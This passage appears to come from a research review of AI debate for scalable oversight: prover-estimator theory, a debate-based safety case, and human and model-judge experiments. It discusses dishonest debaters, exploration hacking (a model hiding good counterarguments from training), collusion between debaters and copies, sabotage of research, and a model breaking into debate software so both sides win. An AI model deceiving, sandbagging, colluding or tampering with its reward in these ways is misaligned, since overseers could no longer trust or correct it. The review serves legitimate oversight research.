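*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. The generator, called the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat these steps on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

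The prover earns a reward for showing that the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent. If the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.2, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.9, a prover that said "too low" can expect to earn 0.7 times the weight of that round. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities as the standard of comparison. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest prover that eventually exposes an inconsistency can recover all its earlier losses. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's initial estimate.

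Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a large number has no factor up to its square root, and divides that range into ten intervals, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator has run a primality test, which shows that the claim is false but not which interval contains the factor. It therefore reports that the main claim is false and that each interval has a 0.9 chance of containing no factor. If the prover picks an interval at random and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero. The estimator's probabilities are also consistent with its belief that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. The prover therefore can't gain from its obfuscated argument unless it can find the factor itself.

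This works by letting the critic win without naming a flaw, which makes it an awkward solution if the question is whether an opponent makes a model state what it detects. The estimator honestly reports that something is wrong and how its doubt is spread, but a programmer who needed to know which of ten functions contained a bug would learn only that each was probably fine. The theory addresses whether the generator's answer is correct, not whether critiques are valid.

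Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward if it can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a literature in which two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. Overturning a quarter of those favourable studies would remove the majority, so ε = 1/4 can change the conclusion with certainty and ρ is 4. For an argument in which ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. If exactly one subclaim is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each has only a 1/10 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails. Long mathematical proofs are also unstable in this way, and they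 suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for the rest. In software, a prover could make its case more stable by supplying many tests, so that the evidence for the code doesn't depend on any single one.

If stability fails, an honest prover may lose even though it is right. A dishonest prover gains nothing from this, because the other half of the theorem does not assume stability. For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to a ceiling proportional to how often its answers are correct.

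The size of these quantities creates practical difficulties. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so training would have to pick out a very small signal. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing it the way the proof does requires the correct answers, so the proof does not show how to train one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which used a different definition of stability. Other researchers have tried training language models as provers and estimators.

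### What training would have to achieve

A favourable equilibrium is of little use if training doesn't reach it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their imagined system does AI research inside a company, where it could sabotage the work by producing false results. Their case for its safety has four parts:

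1. Training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only at some small rate.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising much.
4. An error rate that low can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first of these claims requires adequate exploration, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If a critic never mentions a certain kind of flaw during training, it never receives the reward for doing so, however large. Buhl and colleagues are particularly concerned with exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that training would otherwise reinforce, such as good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about. They propose several ways to look for this, including training one debater further while the other stays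 fixed, but say they don't know how to get a robust guarantee.

Ordinary training could fail too. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both players become honest, stop being able to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a player that starts lying again. A generator that is much stronger than its critic could also tell lies that the critic can't refute. Self-play reduces this risk, although moving first or second may still be an advantage.

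The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments and human judgements without large systematic errors. If the protocol is prover-estimator debate, the arguments must also be stable. Random errors in human judgements should average out over training, but a bias that people share would repeatedly reward the same false claims. Buhl and colleagues also point out that a prover in prover-estimator debate could define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next. A judge who sees only the final subclaim would miss the switch. Cross-examination, an earlier technique, guards against this by letting a debater ask a saved copy of the opponent what it meant.

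Collusion could undermine the case in several places. Buhl and colleagues consider whether a model that stands in for human judges might deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps together with the system it scores. They also consider secret coordination between two deployed copies of the system, one advising researchers and the other running experiments. They give less attention to collusion between the debaters. A zero-sum reward discourages this because any vote the critic gives away counts against it. This works only if the debaters care about the reward and the game stays zero-sum. Irving and colleagues note that a powerful enough model might break into the debate software and arrange for both debaters to win.

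The last two claims restrict where the argument applies. The research system would work in an offline data centre that its developers reset after each task, so that causing serious harm would take many bad actions rather than one. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Opponents with the same knowledge

One theoretical result suggests that the critic adds nothing in self-play, where both debaters have the same knowledge. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) compares debate with RLAIF on a single model. The paper represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a shared mathematical space, and an output's quality as how far it extends in one preferred direction. RLAIF lets a model reach the best score its own knowledge allows, while debate lets two models reach the best score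 their combined knowledge allows.

The advantage of debate is √(K² + η²) − K, where K is the better model's score on its own and η measures the useful knowledge that only the other model has. For K = 0.8, debate adds 0.2 when η is 0.6 but only about 0.006 when η is 0.1. When the models have the same knowledge, η is zero and so is the advantage. Young therefore describes self-play between identical models as the degenerate case.

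Young also finds that strong competition can do harm when the best answer requires both models to contribute. Suppose an answer scores 1.0 if both models share what they know, 0.6 if both hold back, and 0.2 if only one shares (the numbers are invented). Each model receives this score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it holds back. If the first model shares, the second does too, because it receives 1.0 for sharing and 0.7 for holding back. But if the first holds back, so does the second, and each receives 1.1. The first model therefore holds back, and the answer scores 0.6. This game is not zero-sum, because the models share most of their payoff, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the debates of Irving and colleagues.

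Young's claim about identical models also assumes that the judge scores every output perfectly and that RLAIF already gets the best output the model's knowledge allows. Together, these assumptions exclude cases where a model detects a flaw and leaves it unstated. A perfect judge would see that the log function returns nine entries and would need no critic. The careful judge in the earlier example accepted the function 70% of the time until the critic mentioned the missing entry. A critic with exactly the generator's knowledge could have done that, because it was the judge who lacked the information. Young argues that the judge's errors make no difference when the players share the same knowledge, since both methods end at the same output. That holds only if a critic's objections don't change which errors the judge makes, but debate is meant to change them.

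## Debates judged by people

Researchers can use human judges to test whether an opponent's objections correct a judge's errors. Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers reduce each question to the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, assign a debater to argue for each, and count how often the judge picks the correct answer. Nobody trains the debaters or lets them choose their sides, so the results are mostly about what changes the judge's mind and whether it changes for a good reason.

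### Arguments alongside the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. Each wrote an argument of up to 500 characters for one answer and picked one to three short quotations to support it. The writers earned a bonus for every judge they persuaded, and the bonus was five times as large when their answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

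The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story, too little time to read it. They worked under three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They did best with the quotations and no arguments. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers, and careful readers had considered it the best decoy. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments.

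In a survey of 91 workers, those who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments. Workers also slightly favoured the side that wrote more, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although correct arguments were not longer than incorrect ones.

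One possible explanation is that the two writers worked independently, so neither could expose an error in the other's case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The writer defending the wrong answer claimed that the ship was delivering them to bounty hunters, and the writer of the rebuttal pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writer rebutting the correct answer wrongly called the argument for it deceptive because it left out the ill intent of the ship's masters, who were "likely bounty hunters", so the judge had to weigh an unfounded accusation as well as a valid one.

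Sixteen judges, selected for accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They gave one verdict after the first arguments and another after the rebuttals. In the final round, judges who read everything were right 72.2% of the time, and those who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. When the researchers paid judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the figures fell to 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a significant effect on accuracy.

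Parrish and colleagues checked a sample of the rebuttals by hand and found that 90% of those for the correct answer and 85% of those for the incorrect answer clearly responded to the opposing argument. Exposing an error may have added little because judges had the story and could look for errors themselves. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, also had no clear error to expose because both answers were partly defensible.

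These null results are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Judges in the comparison condition already had quotations chosen by two opposing writers, and much of an opponent's value may lie in choosing them. The experiments show that adding arguments and rebuttals to the quotations had no measurable benefit, but not how well judges would do with only one side's evidence.

### Taking the story away

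Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made the judge depend on the debaters by hiding the story from her. She saw only the two answers, what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted. The software highlighted real quotations, so a debater could not make one up. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

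After every round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Her score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability she assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who continued twice and ended at 80% scored −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42, while one who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1. Each debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability for her side, so she gained from any objection that raised that probability a little, even if it didn't win the debate.

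For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which the expert defended the wrong answer half the time and had twice as much space per turn. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The researchers added consultancies four months into data collection, and the participants changed over time, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

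Debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultancies 5.8%, so more quotation cannot explain debate's advantage. Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent could refute it but doesn't. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has to keep asking for evidence.

The judges' mistakes partly support this account. Dishonest consultants misled judges 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get a key piece of evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. The flaw she exposes is then usually an omission by the other side.

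Judges sometimes chose the wrong answer even when the honest debater had named the flaw. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. These categories overlap, and the percentages are based on only about two dozen mistakes. Still, they match two of the obstacles from the theory, in which the critic doesn't state the decisive objection or the judge doesn't take it in.

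Judges usually turned sharply against a debater whose opponent exposed an obvious lie, although the researchers had not told them to. Irving and colleagues hoped for judges like this. But dishonest debaters sometimes persuaded a judge that their honest opponent had lied, and at least one debater with the correct answer lied because she thought it would help her win.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges also rated it as much worse at engaging with the other side. As a consultant, it was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one. The result is better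 evidence of GPT-4's skill in 2023 than of whether an able opponent helps.

### Model debaters with better arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the story from the judge but used stronger model debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

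The researchers selected 21 of 30 human judges based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The selection did not use the correct answers. Human judges made 953 judgements in the test phase, and models judged similar debates. The researchers also measured how well human and model judges did when they saw only the question and the two answers.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No adviser |
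|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Human judges were 18 points more accurate with a single adviser who was wrong half the time than with no adviser, and adding an opponent raised their accuracy by another 10 points. The total length of the arguments was the same with and without the opponent, so the extra 10 points did not come from more text. Judges who could question the debaters after each round were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, because questions let judges direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

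Khan and colleagues also used model judges to test whether skill helps the honest side more. They gave each debater two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for defending correct answers (E꜀) and one for defending incorrect ones (Eᵢ). If two copies of the same model debate, the honest copy should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^((Eᵢ − E꜀)/400)). A 50-point advantage gives 57%, and a 200-point advantage gives 76%. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer, so judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. Selecting consultants for persuasiveness, however, helped the dishonest ones more, and judges became less accurate.

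This directly supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least on this task. It could also explain the flat GPT-4 result of 2023, when the models were not yet good enough at either deception or argument. However, some of the honest side's advantage could come from the models' earlier training, which had rewarded honesty. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold for deceptive models.

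Khan and colleagues also tried to improve arguments by having a model write critiques of a draft, which the debater then revised using the best critique. These debaters were less persuasive than those that picked the best of several drafts. The researchers infer that writing a useful critique is harder for models than recognising a good argument, which is similar to the gap between stating flaws and detecting them.

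The evidence again suggests that verified quotations swayed the human judges. Judges most often got a debate wrong because the honest debater made a weak case, usually by choosing its quotations badly. In consultancies, their mistakes usually came from failing to extract the key quotation. Khan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

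This seems to conflict less with the 2022 results than it first appears, because the judges had different material to work from. Judges who had the story and both sides' quotations gained nothing from the arguments, while judges who had neither gained a great deal from debaters who could show them the right sentences. It is still unclear how much of the 10 points gained by adding an opponent comes from rebuttal and how much from a second set of quotations. Separating the two would require judges without the story to read two arguments whose writers had not seen each other's work. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes such a control, called "double consultancy", for debaters trained on this reading task.

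### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges have no prior opinion about a story they don't know. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's initial confidence was between 45% and 55%. But people who supervise real systems often have beliefs about the subject, some of them wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared AI debate with consultancy, using participants with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. They concluded that debate is a promising way to oversee AI on contested subjects.

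Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also started from people's beliefs and hid no text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second.

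Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words each. The whole study had 507 participants, each in only one condition. In the basic procedure, participants picked a statement, read a debate about it and picked again. The researchers tried to balance each condition between people with correct and incorrect general beliefs.

Judges' accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% (38 of 92 judges) to 57.6% (53 of 92). After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% (41 of 80) to 48.8% (39 of 80). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate, unlike consultancy, corrects people's beliefs.

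The groups' starting accuracies make this less clear. The debate group began well below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points if the debate had only made people unsure enough to guess at random. The same effect would not have changed the consultancy group's accuracy. If 92 people guessed at random, 53 or more would be right about 9% of the time. The two groups' final accuracies also differ by only nine points, and with groups this small, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

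Results from other groups in the study make pure guessing less plausible. Among people who were going to discuss the question in a group afterwards, the share who were right rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate, though this gain was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In this group and the main debate group combined, 61.3% were right after the debate. This suggests that the debates not only showed judges that there was another side, but also gave many of them a reason to prefer the truth.

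In another condition, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. After the supersonic debate, for instance, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues take the similarity to the main result as a sign that corrections carry over to related questions. However, the interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the study can't establish that they do.

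Judges in this experiment, where debaters could assert facts that nobody checked, were much less accurate than judges who had verified quotations, even when they felt sure. Among judges with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. When Khan and colleagues dropped verdicts below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. The subjects differ too much for a clean comparison, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if judges rely heavily on evidence they can trust.

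Combining judges' verdicts helped more than having the judges discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues used majority votes, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2% compared with 63.0%. Voting reduces the effect of individual lapses, such as missing a clear argument, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

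### People compared with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the same kind of debate to model judges, with more mixed results than the paper's title implies. Without instructions about what to believe, the larger models were right 85% to 93% of the time before they read the debate, so they had less room to improve than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

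The researchers wrote a true or false general belief into each model's instructions to imitate people's prior beliefs. This lowered initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant gains. Among judges given a false belief, Gemini's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model that keeps a false belief may only be following its instructions, so it is not closely comparable to a person who won't change her mind.

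This study and that of Khan and colleagues both found that debate helps people, but their results for models differ. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%, far more than any model gained in this one. Those judges couldn't read the story but received quotations from it. In this study, the model judges often knew the answer already, and a debate gave the false side as much space as the true one. Debate can make such a judge less accurate by presenting a case for an error the judge wouldn't otherwise have made.

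### What a hidden story leaves out

The programmer with the faulty log function has all the code but hasn't inferred that the loop stops one entry too early. A judge in a hidden-story experiment, by contrast, is missing the text itself. She reasons about as well as the debaters, so if someone shows her the right line, she can usually work out the rest. Michael and colleagues estimate that people with the full story could answer about 92.5% of their questions correctly.

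Software can confirm that a quotation is in the story, but not that a conclusion follows from it. The argument about bounty hunters quoted a real line, in which the alien machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. Most adults can see that the step from that line to bounty hunters is weak. In a physics derivation or a long program, the judge may understand neither the faulty step nor the objection to it, and a verified quotation then does little to help her choose between them.

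Stories also make it easier for the critic to find what is wrong. A debater can search 5,000 words for the line that contradicts her opponent, so she is seldom in the position of the physics debaters who knew that an argument failed but could not say where. Michael and colleagues note that their debaters may also have missed dishonest strategies that would defeat the method. All the debates in this section are free-form, meaning that the players write whatever they like instead of following a step-by-step protocol such as prover-estimator debate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format.

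The experiments also can't measure how much debaters detect but don't say. The researchers told debaters which answer to defend, so they didn't have to work out that the other answer was wrong, and they couldn't concede. An honest debater who left out important evidence may have seen it and judged it unhelpful, or may never have noticed it. The researchers didn't ask debaters to report separately what they had found.

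The accuracy figures also don't measure whether the objections were true. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues observe that research on oversight has mostly scored yes-or-no verdicts and paid far less attention to whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found its actual flaw. Michael and colleagues closely read the transcripts of wrong verdicts to see what had gone wrong, as did Khan and colleagues. This method misses judges who reached the right answer because of a false objection, since their verdicts count as correct.

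*NYU code debates update postmortem* describes an experiment by a New York University group in which people who could not program judged debates between models about what a given function would return for a given input. The debaters' advantage over the judges was therefore programming skill. The group dropped the project in that form after two pilots. On easy questions, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently for the wrong answer, and on harder ones both sides made too many mistakes for the judges' verdicts to mean much.

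## Debates judged by weaker models, without training

Researchers can also give debaters an advantage in skill by having a small model judge larger ones. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. On every task, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, when that answer was chosen at random. Debate also made judges more accurate than they were alone on reading questions where they couldn't see the text, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

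Consultancy is a weak baseline when positions are assigned at random, because half the time a capable model argues unopposed for a wrong answer. In a February 2026 study, Elasky and Nakasako let every participant choose its own position. Judges were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of the 16 combinations of task, model and format, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. In the worst case, two GPT-5-mini debaters each defended their own program. When both programs were wrong, the judge, GPT-5-nano, gave the right verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suspected that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other and concluded that one of them must be right.

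Some of those "wrong" programs may have been correct. One task in the original coding benchmark asks for a series of dates from a range that includes both endpoints. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten dates, but the test was written to expect nine. Both debaters' programs returned ten and the judge accepted this, which was scored as a mistake. A judge that rejected both programs would have got credit, so labels like this can make debate look worse than it is. A later review flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, although the February study had already repaired some of them. Faulty tests can't explain everything, because debate with a single solution also trailed consultancy on ARC-AGI grid puzzles, which have exact answers, by 72.6% to 78.0%.

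### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the same two researchers and Naman Goyal kept one generator and let the critic agree or disagree with its solution. After the critic reasons about the solution and takes a position, the generator and critic both make two more speeches, and the judge accepts or rejects the solution. Consultancy leaves out the critic. In two shorter formats without these speeches, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's first message.

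The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers' post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added more than 700 difficult mathematics problems. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for wrong answers and for correct answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of the judge's rejections that were correct with the share of wrong answers it rejected, and the score for correct answers is calculated the same way from its acceptances. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are correct.

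| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and critic's first message | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
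| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The researchers count five of the eight rows as successes for debate over consultancy: both logic rows, the first code row and the first two mathematics rows. The gpt-oss result in mathematics is a doubtful success. Debate beat consultancy by six points, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The gap arose because the consultant's one-sided speeches made the judge perform worse than it did with the solution alone.

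Where debate did help, it mostly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. Of every 1,000 programs the larger Qwen model wrote, about 737 were correct and 263 wrong. The judge accepted about 160 of the wrong programs after consultancy and about 87 after debate. It rejected roughly 35 correct programs in either case.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a partial exception. When it saw only the solution, it rejected many correct grids that it could not have produced itself. The critic's first message made it 33 points more likely to accept a correct answer and 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one. Much of the benefit in that pairing therefore came from the critic agreeing with the solution rather than stating flaws.

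The later speeches added almost nothing. In the three successful logic and code pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of questions. The first message already contained the critic's reasoning and any counterexample it had found, so the result is little evidence about an opponent who holds something back for the rebuttal. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the later speeches changed 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

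### Whether the judge checks the objection

All the debating models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this difference alone does not explain which pairings succeeded. On code and logic, debate helped when the critic was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The critic was slightly worse than the judge at this in the gpt-oss code pairing, and better by less than a point in the smaller Qwen pairing.

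Judges also handled objections differently. One program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. It rejected only totals below n, the number of nodes, when it should have rejected any total below 2n − 1, the smallest possible. When the Qwen3.5-35B judge saw only the solution, it retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge derived it again, tried a small case that neither debater had run, and rejected the program.

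By contrast, the gpt-oss-20B judge rejected a similar objection. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1. The critic named that input, although it misreported the program's output as 0. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. The code had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Claude Opus reviewed samples of the transcripts for signs that judges had done their own checking. In the successful code and logic pairings, it found such checking in at least 88% of correct verdicts after both consultancy and debate. For gpt-oss-20B the rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. After debate, these two judges more often summarised the critic instead of examining the code. No person has yet checked Claude Opus's labels. The two conditions,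 a better critic and a judge that checks, were also both unmet in the same two pairings, so the five pairings can't show which matters more.

Even the good judges look less independent when measured by recall, the share of a given kind of answer that a judge labels correctly. The researchers compared recall when the critic was right with recall when the critic was wrong.

| Debater / judge | Judge's recall, critic right | Judge's recall, critic wrong |
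|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Qwen3.5-35B, the judge that appeared to check its work in 98% of its correct debate verdicts, had the largest drop. That percentage excludes its incorrect verdicts, where uncritical trust in the critic would show. In their post, the researchers suspect that much of the judges' behaviour is "rubber stamping". But critics also tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge would do worse anyway. Separating the effect of trust from that of difficulty would require the judge's recall on those same questions without the critic.

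A better judge also needs the critic less. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, debate's lead over consultancy on code shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the lead to 7.3 points, and making both changes cut it to 1.9, which was not significant. The lead shrank because scores after consultancy rose, while scores after debate hardly changed. The original instructions had told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and construct its own test, and the researchers found that the judge invented bugs in correct programs that both debaters had approved.

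None of these scores measures critique validity, because the critic's own score depends only on whether it agreed or disagreed. The stances do give a lower bound on the number of false objections. On code, 15% to 33% of the critics' disagreements were with correct programs, and on logic the figure was 3% to 8%. In one case, the critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot a line that reduced a counter, and reported an output of −1 where the program printed 3. After the generator pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that can't run the code can easily believe an invented trace like this, whereas an invented rule for a grid puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

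A critic's agreement can be equally uninformative. The researchers at first left mathematics out because a final answer can be correct even when the argument for it is not. In one pilot debate, the critic approved an unproved claim that the whole solution depended on, and the final number happened to be right.

### Two objections from Julian Michael

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with hidden stories, commented on the post that macro-F1 might favour debate. Suppose half the answers are correct and a judge guesses at random. The judge is right half the time however many answers it accepts, but its macro-F1 is 0.50 if it accepts half of them and about 0.40 if it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept answers, so debate could score higher without helping judges tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

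The researchers replied by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted answers as often as the real judges did. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, these scores were 0.498 after debate and 0.487 after consultancy. This one-point difference is far too small to explain the 14-point difference between the real judges' scores.

They also gave results for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. In the example of 1,000 programs, the judge accepted 95% of the correct ones under either method, but rejected 39% of the wrong ones after consultancy and 67% after debate. Balanced accuracy therefore rose from about 67% to 81%. Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores zero. The gain in J was significant in all five successful pairings, but this does not separately confirm the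 gain in balanced accuracy, because J is calculated from it.

The reply supports the existence of an effect better than it supports the effect's size. For the larger Qwen pairing in mathematics, debate's lead over consultancy is 15.5 points of macro-F1, but only 6.3 points of balanced accuracy and 2.5 points of plain accuracy. On code, the same pairing gained 7.6 points of plain accuracy, and the two logic pairings gained about 11 each. Michael's worry was well founded for mathematics, but much less so for logic and code.

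He also objected that a critic free to choose its side is not an adversary, and that the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The researchers agreed that their debates were not adversarial, so the experiments show that a second opinion can help a weak judge but don't test the effect of an opponent.

### A reward for a critic that may agree

For future training, the researchers proposed a mixed-sum reward, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. When the critic disagrees, the winner of the dispute gains reward and the loser loses it. When the critic agrees, both lose reward if the answer is wrong, and neither gets anything otherwise. The researchers didn't specify the amounts or who decides whether an agreed answer is wrong.

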